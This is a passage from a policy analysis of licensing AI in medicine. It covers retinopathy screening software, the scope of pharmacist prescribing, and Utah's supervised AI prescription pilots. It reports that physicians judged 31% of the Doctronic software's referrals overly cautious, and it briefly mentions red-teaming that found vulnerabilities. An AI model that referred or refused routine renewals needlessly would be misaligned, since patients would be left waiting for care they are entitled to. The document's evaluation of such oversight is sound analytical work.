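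All eight systems caught at least 95.8% of proliferative cases. Of 18,887 visits by patients who needed referral but still saw well, each system cleared between five and 24 that had led to an urgent referral. These results make a good case for letting some of the systems clear patients on their own, but they also show that certification alone is a poor guide to performance. Because 17 suppliers did not take part, a government that wants comparisons like this may have to make participation a condition of sale.

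### What happened in ordinary use

Accurate software protects a patient's sight only if the patient takes the test and then sees a specialist. In a randomised trial by Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, both improved when young people with diabetes had an AI eye exam where they were already receiving care, with a result in ten minutes, instead of the usual advice to visit an eye doctor. The *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop* gives a completion rate of 22% under usual care, and says that autonomous AI raised screening from 49% to 95% in children's clinics. IDx-DR's 2018 authorisation covers only adults, and a benefit this large would not extend it to younger patients.

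*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a trial in Rwanda that randomised 275 patients whom software had marked for referral. Of those who got the result immediately, 51.5% went on to see a specialist, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for human grading. In an American cohort included in the meta-analysis *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025), follow-up rates were 35.5% with AI and 12% without, but that study was not randomised, and the AI assisted human graders instead of replacing them. Follow-up was higher with the software in both places, but about half or more of the patients still did not see a specialist.

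Accuracy has held up reasonably well outside the original trials. The review *From validation to public health impact* (2026) cites a synthesis of 34 real-world studies that found a pooled sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 89%. Those figures cover only gradable images, and the results varied with the camera and the country's income level. The Danish study found a high proportion of false positives.

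False positives largely determine whether autonomous software saves specialists any work. In London, the eight systems would have sent between 23% and 74% of visits to human graders. Sparing graders about three-quarters of visits could make a large difference to a screening service, but sparing them only a quarter might not cover the cost of buying and monitoring the software.

Complaints are a poor measure of how often a diagnostic device makes mistakes. The FDA's page listed a single adverse event report for the whole class, from 2025, involving glaucoma and raised pressure in the eye. But a patient whom software has wrongly cleared may not notice any loss of vision for years, and may never connect it with the test. A regulator can find such errors by having experts regrade a sample of images. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Yin and colleagues,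 2025) used about 1% of photographs to assess Google's software after its deployment at an Indian eye hospital.

Uptake in the United States has been slow, and legal permission was only one of several obstacles. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) repeats the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics using IDx-DR. But Dvey-Aharon and colleagues say that IDx-DR and EyeArt together account for less than 0.1% of American retinopathy screenings, even though payment is available. They blame desktop cameras, slow imaging and the need for eye drops, which 23.6% of patients in the IDx-DR trial required. They are selling an alternative, but their explanation is plausible.

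### Whether the method works beyond one disease

Critics of this precedent say that retinopathy is unusually easy to test. *From validation to public health impact* explains that this is because clinics take the same kind of photograph every time, experts agree on disease thresholds, and the result leads to a clear choice about referral. A request to renew a blood-pressure tablet has none of these advantages. The relevant facts might be in a laboratory report, in another clinic's records or only in the patient's memory, and no reading centre exists to grade the decision.

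The narrow question excluded even some other eye problems. Eleven participants in the IDx-DR trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. It was not required to, and its label warns of this limit, but patients may still take "not detected" to mean that nothing is wrong.

Sample size is also a problem. The IDx-DR investigators planned for at least 149 people with the disease. Suppose there are ten equally common reasons to refuse a renewal, such as failing kidneys or a new drug interaction, and a regulator wants 149 examples of each. The trial would need 1,490 unsafe requests. If one request in ten is unsafe, it would have to enroll about 14,900 patients.

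Supporters of measured performance can reply that no licensing board tests physicians this thoroughly. They can also point out that, however messy the inputs to a renewal are, the software can only renew the prescription or refer the patient. A panel of physicians with the full record could judge that choice for thousands of consecutive requests. This would be expensive but possible, and it would test the software on the mix of cases it would handle in practice.

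The reply works for renewals of a few well-understood drugs. It is much weaker for software that takes any complaint from any patient and may recommend anything, because a trial of ordinary cases would include few examples of most dangerous conditions. The software could then perform well on average while failing completely on one of them. The FDA's reasoning about slow progression would not apply either, since a patient given the wrong drug may be harmed long before the next check.

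## The case for a fixed scope: pharmacist prescribing

A legislature could avoid much of that difficulty by limiting which complaints and patients software may handle. Under the third position, lawmakers would identify which decisions are safe enough to delegate and list them in the statute. The argument is that risk depends more on the decision than on who makes it. Renewing a stable patient's blood-pressure prescription is less dangerous than choosing a cancer treatment, whether a physician, a pharmacist or a program does it.

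Pharmacist prescribing is the best precedent. Pharmacists know a lot about medicines but have much less diagnostic training than physicians, so governments that let them prescribe have had to work out which prescriptions do not require a physician's diagnostic skill.

### The ladder of authority

Pharmacists' powers range from a single emergency supply to prescribing on their own judgement.

| Kind of authority | What the pharmacist may do | What limits it |
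|---|---|---|
| Emergency refill | Supply more of a medicine the patient already takes, without the prescriber's authorisation | The type of drug and the quantity |
| Statewide protocol | Treat any patient who meets published criteria | A protocol written by a state agency |
| Collaborative practice agreement | Start or change treatment | Terms agreed with a physician or other prescriber |
| Independent prescribing | Choose the treatment | A legal list of drugs or conditions, or a general standard of care |

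Most states allow emergency refills. Usually, a pharmacist who has tried in good faith to reach the prescriber and failed may dispense more of a long-term medicine that is not a controlled drug (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, memorandum of 6 May 2026). Arizona and Oklahoma allow this only in a declared state of emergency. Utah's rule covers medicines that the patient is currently using and that the pharmacy has on file. The pharmacist may supply 30 days' worth or the quantity last dispensed.

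Pharmacists have traditionally gained wider powers through collaborative agreements with physicians. By 2020, 49 states and the District of Columbia allowed these agreements, according to *Pharmacist Prescriptive Authority* (Adams, 2020). *Exploring the Evolving Role of Pharmaceutical Services in Community Pharmacies* explains that some agreements cover one named patient and others a whole group, such as everyone with influenza who does not need referral. But a pharmacist must first find a willing physician, and Adams notes that physicians may see a local pharmacy as a competitor. A statewide protocol removes the need for an agreement with an individual physician.

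It is hard to say whether a protocol or an agreement gives a pharmacist more freedom. Adams counts statewide protocols as autonomous because no physician has to consent. But *Effectiveness and safety of pharmacist prescribing* (Teahan, Sharp and colleagues, 2026) puts protocol prescribing at the bottom of its scale because it leaves the pharmacist so little discretion. For software, limited discretion could be an advantage, because a regulator can check whether a program follows a written protocol far more easily than whether it has good judgement.

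### How Idaho wrote its list, and then dropped it

Idaho moved up this ladder over about 20 years. Adams, who worked at the state's Board of Pharmacy, describes how legislators first removed the need for an agreement one product at a time, starting in 2011 with fluoride supplements and vaccines for people aged 12 and over. Drugs that reverse opioid overdoses followed in 2015, adrenaline injectors in 2016, and tuberculosis skin tests and stop-smoking drugs in early 2017. By then some legislators were complaining about having to pass a separate bill for each kind of medicine.

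Later in 2017 they passed a law letting the board add drugs that met any one of four conditions. The board could not add controlled drugs, biological products or drugs that a pharmacy mixes itself. Its first rules, in July 2018, covered more than 20 categories of drugs and devices, and in 2019 the legislature let pharmacists apply the four conditions without waiting for a rule. In the wording of the Idaho Legislature's *2021 Idaho Code* (2021), pharmacists could prescribe for conditions that:

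- "do not require a new diagnosis";
- "are minor and generally self-limiting";
- "have a test that is used to guide diagnosis or clinical decision-making", if federal law exempts the test from most laboratory rules, as it does for simple tests with a low risk of a wrong result;
- in the pharmacist's professional judgement, "threaten the health or safety of the patient" unless the pharmacy dispenses the medicine immediately.

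In an emergency, the pharmacist could supply only enough to last until someone else could see the patient.

These categories limit harm in different ways. When no new diagnosis is needed, a physician has already made the hardest decision. A minor, self-limiting illness will usually clear up even if the treatment doesn't work. A test gives the pharmacist evidence that doesn't depend on how well the patient describes the symptoms. A small emergency supply limits how long a mistake can cause harm.

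However, somebody still has to decide whether a patient fits a category. A person with high blood pressure who asks for more tablets seems to need no new diagnosis, but swollen ankles might mean they do. Idaho's board made this judgement more important by listing conditions instead of individual drugs. Adams explains that one drug can have several uses, and that a list of drugs would need amending whenever guidelines changed or the FDA approved a new product. For software, a list of drugs has a great advantage because a pharmacy's computer can automatically reject an order for anything not on it, whereas no computer can automatically reject a patient whose illness only looks minor.

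Idaho no longer defines pharmacy practice by the four categories. The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1245* (2022) proposed repealing the section that contained them, and the definition reproduced in the Legislature's *House Bill No. 527* (2024) omits them. Under the resulting law, the Legislature's *Practice of Pharmacy* (2024), pharmacists decide for themselves whether an act is within their scope. They must ask whether any law expressly prohibits it, whether it fits their own education, training and experience, and whether a reasonable and prudent person with a similar background would do it in a similar setting.

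Idaho went further in 2025. The Idaho Division of Occupational and Professional Licenses' *2025 Legislative Update* (2025) describes a law that moved the remaining pharmacy rules into statute and still required prescribing pharmacists to have a diagnosis, a genuine relationship with the patient and adequate records. The new section, the Idaho Legislature's *Pharmacist Prescribing* (2025), also requires pharmacists to recognise the limits of their knowledge and refer patients when appropriate. That September, the Idaho Board of Pharmacy's *Pharmaceutical Care Services* (2025) included "diagnosing the patient's health status or condition" among the services pharmacists may offer. Other states are keeping their lists but adding to them. TRC Healthcare's *2025 Legislative Sessions Summary* (2025) reports that many states expanded pharmacists' authority that year, in areas including reproductive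 care, HIV prevention and opioid treatment.

Idaho's current law would be a poor model for software, because a program would have to judge the limits of its own competence and no board could discipline it for getting them wrong. The closed list of 2017 is a better model. But Idaho's history suggests that a list will grow once people are used to it, so a legislature should decide in advance what evidence each addition requires. Adams says that Idaho's board considered only safety and effectiveness when it reviewed the literature, and mainly added drugs that pharmacists elsewhere had already prescribed successfully. Nobody could apply that test to the first AI system to prescribe a drug, because there would be no earlier record of success.

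### Alberta and England

Alberta mainly restricts which pharmacists may prescribe, rather than which conditions they may treat. A pharmacist with "additional prescribing authorization" may start, change or stop a treatment. At the end of 2025, 4,334 of the province's clinical pharmacists (66%) had this authorization, according to the Alberta College of Pharmacy's *Additional prescribing authorization matters for safe pharmacy practice in Alberta* (2026). According to a Government of Yukon summary, the authorization does not expire, and pharmacists may prescribe only for officially approved uses, uses that the clinical literature accepts, or approved research.

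Pharmacists without the authorisation may still renew a prescription if their assessment supports it, but only as originally written. Under the Alberta College of Pharmacy's *Clarifying prescribing authority for pharmacists* (2026), even changing the dose counts as managing the treatment, which requires the authorisation. The same limit would be useful for software. A program could renew a blood-pressure tablet at the same strength, but would have to refer anyone who needed a different dose.

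The college has also had to stop pharmacists without the authorisation from assessing patients themselves and then asking an authorised colleague elsewhere to issue the prescription. The prescribing pharmacist must make their own assessment, and must either see the patient in person or already have an established professional relationship with them. A remote physician who signed prescriptions based on an AI interview would be doing much the same thing as the authorised colleague.

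England's Pharmacy First scheme began in January 2024 with a list of seven named conditions, including sinusitis, shingles and uncomplicated urinary infections in women under 65. A written protocol for each condition sets out which patients the pharmacist may treat, which need referral, and which medicines the pharmacist may supply without a prescription. British pharmacists with further training can also prescribe independently. Pharmacy First is the easiest of these schemes to turn into rules for software, though its protocols still rely on the pharmacist to recognise the condition.

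### How well pharmacists prescribe

The best-known randomised trial took place in rural Alberta. *Improving hypertension management through pharmacist prescribing* (Charrois, McAlister and colleagues, 2011) describes its design, which randomly assigned patients with high blood pressure to a control group or to enhanced care from a pharmacist who could prescribe. According to the review *Coordinated Primary-Care Access in Rural and Suburban Alberta*, systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) fell over six months by an average of 18.3 mmHg in the pharmacist group and 11.8 mmHg in the control group. The difference after statistical adjustment was 6.6 mmHg, and the odds of reaching the target pressure were 2.32 times as high in the pharmacist group. A larger Alberta trial of 723 patients combined prescribing with a search for people at high risk and regular follow-up. Estimated cardiovascular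 risk fell 21% more in the group receiving this care than in the control group.

Those results are encouraging, but the power to prescribe may explain only part of them. *Pharmacists delivering hypertension care services* pooled 95 randomised trials with 31,168 participants and found that pharmacist care lowered systolic pressure by an average of 5.3 mmHg. Most of the trials included patient education, and in about half, pharmacists gave feedback to other clinicians. Patients in the Alberta trials may have benefited mainly from talking to someone who followed up on their treatment. Software that only issued renewals might not have the same effect.

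Teahan and colleagues reviewed prescribing more broadly, covering 39 studies and 153 measured outcomes. Nearly all of the studies compared pharmacists with physicians.

| Result | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No significant difference | 74 |
| Significantly better with pharmacist prescribing | 46 |
| Better with non-pharmacist prescribing | 4 |
| No statistical test reported | 29 |

The tally favours pharmacists, but the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for 142 outcomes and low for the other 11. Only 11 of the studies were randomised, and many of the rest did not control for differences between pharmacists' and physicians' patients. If pharmacists mostly treated people with simpler problems, they would appear safer than they were.

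The review also treats the lack of a significant difference as a sign that the care was equivalent, but only a non-inferiority test could rule out a difference large enough to matter. Most of the studies did not test independent prescribing. Of the 20 that measured safety, nine involved collaborative agreements and only five involved pharmacists who prescribed independently.

Evidence on minor ailments is weaker still. The British Columbia government's drug plan has published an overview of its scheme from June 2023 to May 2025. The BC Pharmacy Association's *Scope of Practice Round-up* (2025) says that the overview records how many visits ended with a prescription, a referral or neither, and how the scheme affected hospital and physician services. It would be worrying if pharmacists never turned patients away, and these figures can show whether they do, but not whether they chose the right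 patients to treat. Teahan and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found significant cost savings from minor-ailment prescribing, but savings do not show that the prescribing was safe.

Idaho's board had received no reports of safety problems by 2020, about two years after its first rules took effect. This is only mildly reassuring, because complaints are a poor measure of mistakes in pharmacist prescribing, just as they are for diagnostic devices.

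### Missed diagnoses, antibiotics and profit

The most serious objection to letting pharmacists treat minor illnesses is that they might miss a diagnosis. Adams quotes a physician who asked how a pharmacist would distinguish an ordinary sore throat from cancer. Idaho addressed this risk in 2018 by requiring every prescribing pharmacist to follow an assessment protocol based on current guidelines or research. For example, under the board's model protocol for influenza, pharmacists were to refer anyone whose blood oxygen was below 90%. A pharmacy that could not measure blood oxygen was not supposed to prescribe for influenza.

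Adams cites several studies in which protocols helped pharmacists identify patients who needed a physician. Idaho also required pharmacists to notify the patient's primary care provider, which gave someone else a chance to notice a mistake. But about a quarter of patients who seek care for minor ailments at a pharmacy have no such provider, so they lack this safeguard.

Antibiotics raise a different problem, because an unnecessary course may do the patient little harm but helps resistant bacteria spread, and many small mistakes can together endanger the public. *Pharmacist-Led Diagnostics* describes how some American states have responded with "test-and-treat" laws, which let pharmacists test for influenza, COVID-19 or the bacteria that cause strep throat, and in some cases prescribe according to the result. Most of these powers cover only a few conditions and classes of antibiotic. A test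 should prevent many needless prescriptions, but some healthy people carry strep bacteria, so a positive result does not always mean the bacteria caused the sore throat. A statute could also require regulators to track how many antibiotics each pharmacy or program prescribes in total.

Another concern is that pharmacists can usually sell the medicines they prescribe, so they may profit from treating people who don't need treatment. Adams replies that Idaho already lets physicians sell drugs, and had more physician dispensing outlets than retail pharmacies. Idaho's board required pharmacists to use electronic records that let health plans spot early refills and duplicate treatments, and gave itself the power to discipline those who promote unnecessary care. The Alberta College of Pharmacy's *Standards of Practice for Pharmacists and Pharmacy Technicians* require pharmacists who start a treatment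 to tell patients that they may have the prescription filled by someone else.

Those rules help with individual pharmacists, but the pressure may come from their employers. Canadian Healthcare Network (2026) reported a survey in which two-thirds of Ontario's pharmacists said business pressures affected patient care, with far more reports of pressure in corporate and franchise pharmacies. The Mercatus Center, which supports Idaho's reforms, says most opposition to pharmacist prescribing comes from groups such as medical associations, whose members could lose money to competitors. Both complaints are plausible, which is a reason to rely on evidence from people who do not sell the service. The same concern would apply to a company that earned a fee for every renewal its software approved.

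### How Utah's AI office used the precedent

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy relied on pharmacists when it defended Doctronic's pilot in its May memorandum. Critics wanted the company to obtain a patient's full electronic health record before its AI renewed a prescription. Without that record, the software could consult data from Surescripts, a network that shows which medicines pharmacies have dispensed. Dispensing data can show that a patient collected a blood-pressure tablet every month, but not that a recent blood test showed the patient's kidneys were failing.

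The office replied that people often make these decisions with no more information than the AI would have. Emergency departments treat patients they do not know, telehealth services renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they usually cannot see, and physicians sometimes approve renewals from a queue after a limited check. Its clearest example was pharmacists, who in most states, including Utah, already supply more of a long-term medicine based on dispensing history alone. Requiring Doctronic to have the full record would therefore hold AI to a standard that several established services do not meet.

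The memorandum also contains the best reply to this argument. The office conceded that the comparison was "not a complete defense of the Doctronic model", because a pharmacist has other ways of learning about a patient. The two may talk face to face, the local pharmacy has the patient's prescription history, and the pharmacist may remember the patient. A text conversation with an AI does not directly reproduce any of this. The office added that missing information matters most in treating long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

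Even so, the office recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and record why any declined. It argued that the resulting information would be "comparable to, rather than substantially worse than," what several existing services have, and again cited pharmacists' refills. Given the office's own concession, that claim is hard to accept without data. The pilot's formulary was a better argument. It covered about 190 drugs and already excluded those that require routine laboratory monitoring, and the office now proposed to narrow it further.

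Emergency refills also differ from the pilot in who decides whether treatment should continue. A pharmacist who gives a patient 30 more days of tablets covers the time until the prescriber can make that decision. Software that issues renewals makes the decision itself, and could do so repeatedly for years. Utah's refill rule is therefore a good precedent for letting software supply enough medicine to prevent a dangerous interruption, but a much weaker one for letting it take over the prescription.

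### What a list of permitted acts can control

A list limits the damage a single mistake is likely to do. If the law excludes opioids, no mistaken renewal can start an opioid addiction. If it allows only 30 days' supply, a patient who should have stopped taking a tablet will soon have to request another renewal. These limits work even when nobody knows how accurate the software is, so they are especially useful at the start.

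The limits can fail when they depend on facts about the patient. For example, some common blood-pressure drugs can seriously harm a fetus. A list might permit them only for patients who are not pregnant, but this works only if the software asks the right question and the patient knows the answer. One mistake could do much more harm than people would expect from such a common drug.

A list also doesn't control how often mistakes happen. Suppose two programs are allowed to renew the same mild drugs for the same kinds of patients, and each handles 100,000 requests. One wrongly approves 100 of them (0.1%) and the other 5,000 (5%). Both stayed within the list, so both would be equally lawful under a statute that contained nothing else.

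## The case for authority in supervised stages: Utah's prescription pilots

A regulator could learn how often each of those programs makes mistakes while physicians are still there to catch them. Under the fourth position, software starts like a medical trainee, with a licensed person reviewing every decision before it reaches the patient. If the reviews go well, the regulator lets the software act first and has physicians check its decisions afterwards. Later, physicians check only a sample of the decisions.

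Granting authority in supervised stages suits a legislature that doesn't know whether the software is safe and wants to find out without much risk to patients. But somebody has to decide what results would justify less supervision. Otherwise supervision may loosen simply because enough patients have used the service.

### Proposals to license AI like a trainee

Eric Bressman, who complained that Utah had in effect licensed something that is not human, wants governments to license AI more systematically. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) notes that most of the AI tools the FDA has cleared perform narrow tasks. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, already support diagnosis and treatment much more broadly. One company may build such a model, another adapt it and a third extend it, with no clear rule about which of them answers to the regulator,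 according to *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, a summary of the proposal by the University of Pennsylvania's Penn LDI.

The proposed licence is modelled on a physician's career. Software would first take an "AI national board examination", a set of technical tests of defined skills. It would then enter an "AI residency", a supervised pilot at a designated health system. The licence would specify what the software may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Hospitals could set narrower limits and switch the software off if its results fell below their thresholds. Each year the developer would run updated tests and report on clinical performance. A board could put the software on probation, require a fix, or suspend the licence.

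Bressman and his co-authors would ideally create a new federal board to run the scheme. The FDA would still assess products before sale, so that developers did not have to apply to 50 states. State medical boards would handle continuing oversight and discipline. *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial in the same journal, calls the idea a "clever thought experiment". It warns that regulators would need enough expertise to run the system, and that someone would have to define who is responsible for a licensed product.

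According to CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, the proposed licence would cover the base model, the general system on which other companies build their products. Two prescription renewal services could use the same base model and ask patients different questions, so a good record for one would reveal little about the other. The residency would therefore have to test each finished product.

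Software can also change more abruptly than a resident. A resident who has treated 500 patients well will probably treat the next 500 in much the same way, but a developer can alter software overnight. Results from a supervised stage apply only to the version that produced them, so the law needs to specify which updates send a product back to an earlier stage. But a regulator can run software through the same 1,000 test cases before and after every update, which would be impossible with a resident.

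### Utah's regulatory sandbox

Utah runs something close to an AI residency, although it doesn't grant licences. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has a "learning laboratory", or regulatory sandbox, where companies try out products that existing rules obstruct. The office's director, Zach Boyd, explains in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that companies in any sector may apply if Utah law offers no "good regulatory pathway" for their product. The law may be ambiguous, or it may forbid the product. An approved company gets its own rules for one to three years.

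To take part, a company must have the technical expertise, money and capability to use its AI responsibly, and an effective plan to monitor and reduce the risks. These conditions appear in the contracts that Utah signs under the sandbox law. A company could meet all of them without showing how often its software makes mistakes.

Doctronic's proposal offered some evidence of accuracy. It cited a study, co-written by the company's two founders, of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The gap suggests that different diagnoses often led to much the same plan, so agreement on treatment may have been easy to achieve. The study also did not test prescription renewals, the pilot's actual task, which involve longer-term illnesses and different mistakes.

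### What the Doctronic agreement permits

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* was signed on 23 and 24 October 2025, despite its title. Under it, Utah's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to act against Doctronic for authorising prescription renewals without a licence if the company follows the agreed procedures. The division also relaxes some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients, but Doctronic must still log the software's decisions for review. The agreement does not waive federal law or remove an injured patient's right to sue.

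Each renewal still names a human prescriber. The division will not discipline a Doctronic clinician who relies on the software and serves only as the named prescriber, but only if the clinician has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. This condition presumably keeps the ordinary rules in force for clinicians who treat patients directly, but it also gives the named prescriber a legal reason not to call a patient with a question.

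A renewal involves six steps:

1. The patient reads and acknowledges a notice explaining that the service uses AI, what will happen to their data and where to complain.
2. An outside company verifies the patient's identity, partly to stop people from opening several accounts to collect extra medicine.
3. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
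4. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts. If the network shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
5. The software asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
6. The software either approves 30, 60 or 90 more days of the same treatment or refers the case to a physician.

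Patients may ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and may send it to a Doctronic physician if they have concerns. The software must also refer cases when it detects conflicting information, possible complications from the drug, or complexity above "predetermined safety thresholds", which the agreement doesn't specify.

The software may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew a controlled substance. Its formulary has 192 entries in nine classes. Some, such as melatonin and vitamin E, carry little risk, but the list also includes apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. Patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. That limit could stop the software from extending a prescription for years, but the agreement doesn't give a number.

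### Three phases and no pass mark

In phase one, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, the software issues renewals for the next 1,000 patients, and physicians review every decision afterwards. Phase three replaces this with a monthly review of 5% to 10% of renewals, a quarterly analysis of referred cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

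The agreement lists benchmarks for each phase. Phase one tracks the share of requests that the software approves, how often its decisions match physicians' and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed. None of them has a numerical pass mark. The stated aim is "clinical equivalency" with ordinary care, but the agreement doesn't specify how close to physicians' decisions the software must come.

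As written, the pilot moves from one phase to the next based on how many patients it has handled. Utah could still stop a bad system from advancing, because the office may impose further safeguards or end the agreement at any time for any reason. But officials would make that decision after seeing the results, while dealing with a company that wants to proceed.

Officials may have had a good reason to omit a number in 2025, when nobody knew how often physicians would agree with each other about such renewals. A statute could require several physicians to judge the same early cases independently. The regulator could then use their agreement rate to set the pass mark before seeing the software's score.

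Descriptions of the phases vary. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes physician review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, or 2,250 across nine classes. The agreement requires review for only 250 patients in total, fewer than two for each drug on the list if each patient renews one prescription. Dinsmore's version would be much safer, because a program might handle cholesterol tablets well and blood thinners badly. Fierce Healthcare describes a weaker phase two, in which the company checks 10% of cases. If the state has agreed to that change, it has given up the full review of 1,000 patients' renewals, the stage that would reveal most about how the software performs alone.

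The sampling in phase three can estimate how often mistakes happen, but it will miss most individual mistakes. If the software issues 2,000 renewals in a month and two are unsafe, a random 10% sample has only about a one-in-five chance of including at least one of them, and a 5% sample about one in ten. Doctronic also plans to have another AI model check every conversation. This could catch mistakes outside the sample, but the benchmarks don't measure how many it catches.

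### What the first five months found

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted an update on its page for the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. According to the update, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had also analysed the cases in which its software and physicians disagreed, and rated the risk in each as "minor-to-moderate" or lower. Because a licensed practitioner had to authorise every prescription, this record can't show what would have happened to patients if the software had acted alone.

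The same update mentions a third-party red-teaming exercise, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The testers found potential vulnerabilities, which the office considered unlikely to harm typical users because of the pilot's other safeguards. The office added that "hard stops" prevent the software from dispensing controlled substances. That is reassuring about opioids, but some patients lie to get other medicines, and a physician who has known them for years may notice. A supervised stage that includes only honest patients will not test whether the software can detect such lies, so the evidence for every stage should include red teaming.

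The state later published a data sheet on the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare both report its main percentages, but neither gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Phase one is supposed to cover only 250 patients, but some renewed two or three prescriptions.

| Result in the first five months | Share |
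|---|---|
| Requests for which the software recommended renewal | 72% |
| Recommended renewals that the first physician considered appropriate | 91% |
| Recommended renewals that either the first or a second physician considered appropriate | 97% |
| Requests that the software referred to a physician | 28% |
| Referrals that the physician considered justified | 69% |

At these rates, the software would recommend 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first physician would accept about 655 of them and ask for more information, such as laboratory results, on the other 65. A second physician reviewing those 65 would approve all but about 22 on the information available. If the software had been acting alone, it would have sent all 22 to the pharmacy. Some might have been harmless, since a physician who wants another blood test does not necessarily think the drug is dangerous.

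The 91% figure is the rate at which the first physician agreed with the software's recommended renewals. The 97% figure isn't comparable, because it reflects a second physician's review of only the cases the first had questioned, which could only raise the rate of agreement. If the second physician had also reviewed the 655 accepted renewals, some of those might have become disagreements. When referrals are included, the software and the first physician agreed on about 85% of all requests.

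Both physicians also relied on the information the software had gathered. If it had failed to ask about a symptom or accepted a vague answer, the reviewers would probably not have known. A supervisor who sits in with a resident can notice a bad interview, but a physician who only reads the resident's notes may not. Utah could test the software's interviewing by having clinicians interview some of the patients separately. Another limitation is that the reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent review.

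Physicians thought 31% of the referrals were overly cautious. The office called such caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. That would help patients who now wait unnecessarily, but it might also increase unsafe approvals. After such a change, the 91% figure would no longer describe the software in use, so the new version should have to repeat phase one.

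The pilot has not shown much benefit yet. At three months the office had only anecdotes about round-the-clock service, support for several languages and more thorough medical histories, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. Because a physician still reviews every renewal, the pilot also can't show how much physician time the software would save.

The pilot was still in phase one in November 2026, ten months after launch, so either fewer than 250 patients had used it or the state had kept physicians reviewing for longer than the agreement required. The agreement's original 12-month term ended on 24 October and could be extended once, by up to 12 months. The service was still running in November, so the state had presumably extended or replaced the agreement.

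### Changes proposed in May 2026

Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly criticised several drugs on the formulary. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office consulted clinical experts and proposed stricter rules for them:

- **Heart-rhythm drugs.** Doctronic should remove flecainide and similar drugs from the formulary.
- **Blood thinners.** Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the software should ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, interacting drugs and planned procedures, and refer anyone who answers yes. The first renewal should last 30 days. Patients should then see a physician at about day 90 and have a physician review twice a year, with current laboratory results on file.
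- **Steroids.** The software should never renew a short course alone. Patients on long-term prednisone should see a physician at day 60 and every three months after that.
- **Chlorthalidone.** Patients taking this blood-pressure drug should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first renewal and see a physician at day 90.

These proposals would set the level of supervision for each drug instead of using one level for all. Software might eventually renew a cholesterol tablet with little oversight while physicians continued to see every patient on a blood thinner. This is an improvement on the original plan, which could allow less supervision for riskier drugs based on 250 patients taking mostly low-risk ones.

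But the proposals also weaken the office's argument on health records, which relied on the formulary having no drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. In the same memorandum, the office wanted laboratory results for the three blood thinners and chlorthalidone, which were all still on the formulary. A rule requiring records only for those four drugs would have matched the evidence better.

The office rejected a general requirement because it could exclude the patients whom the pilot might help most. It cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and many of them may therefore have no useful record for Doctronic to retrieve. However, the stricter alternative included a free telehealth appointment for such patients, after which Doctronic would keep its own record. That alternative would have delayed some renewals but not excluded everyone without a regular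 doctor.

The proposed screening rules don't mention pregnancy, even though the office listed it among the facts a health record might reveal and the formulary includes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that can harm a fetus. The agreement's required questions don't mention pregnancy either, but a question about recent medical events might bring it up.

### Nolla Health and the newer pilots

Utah's next major pilot relied more on a numerical threshold. Nolla Health's software issues first prescriptions for acne, so it must identify the condition as well as choose a treatment. An adult patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, the software can choose only from treatments the company approved in advance. It may not prescribe oral medicines or treat severe acne.

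In ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), the company gives three conditions for moving to the next stage. Physicians must agree with the software at least 95% of the time, no patient may suffer a serious adverse event, and the state must approve the move in writing.

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Renew an existing prescription | Issue or renew an acne prescription |
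| Drugs | 192 on the original list | Topical acne treatments |
| Physician review before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients |
| Later review | 5–10% of renewals each month | A sample of prescriptions |
| Test for moving on | No numerical pass mark | 95% agreement, no serious adverse events, state approval |

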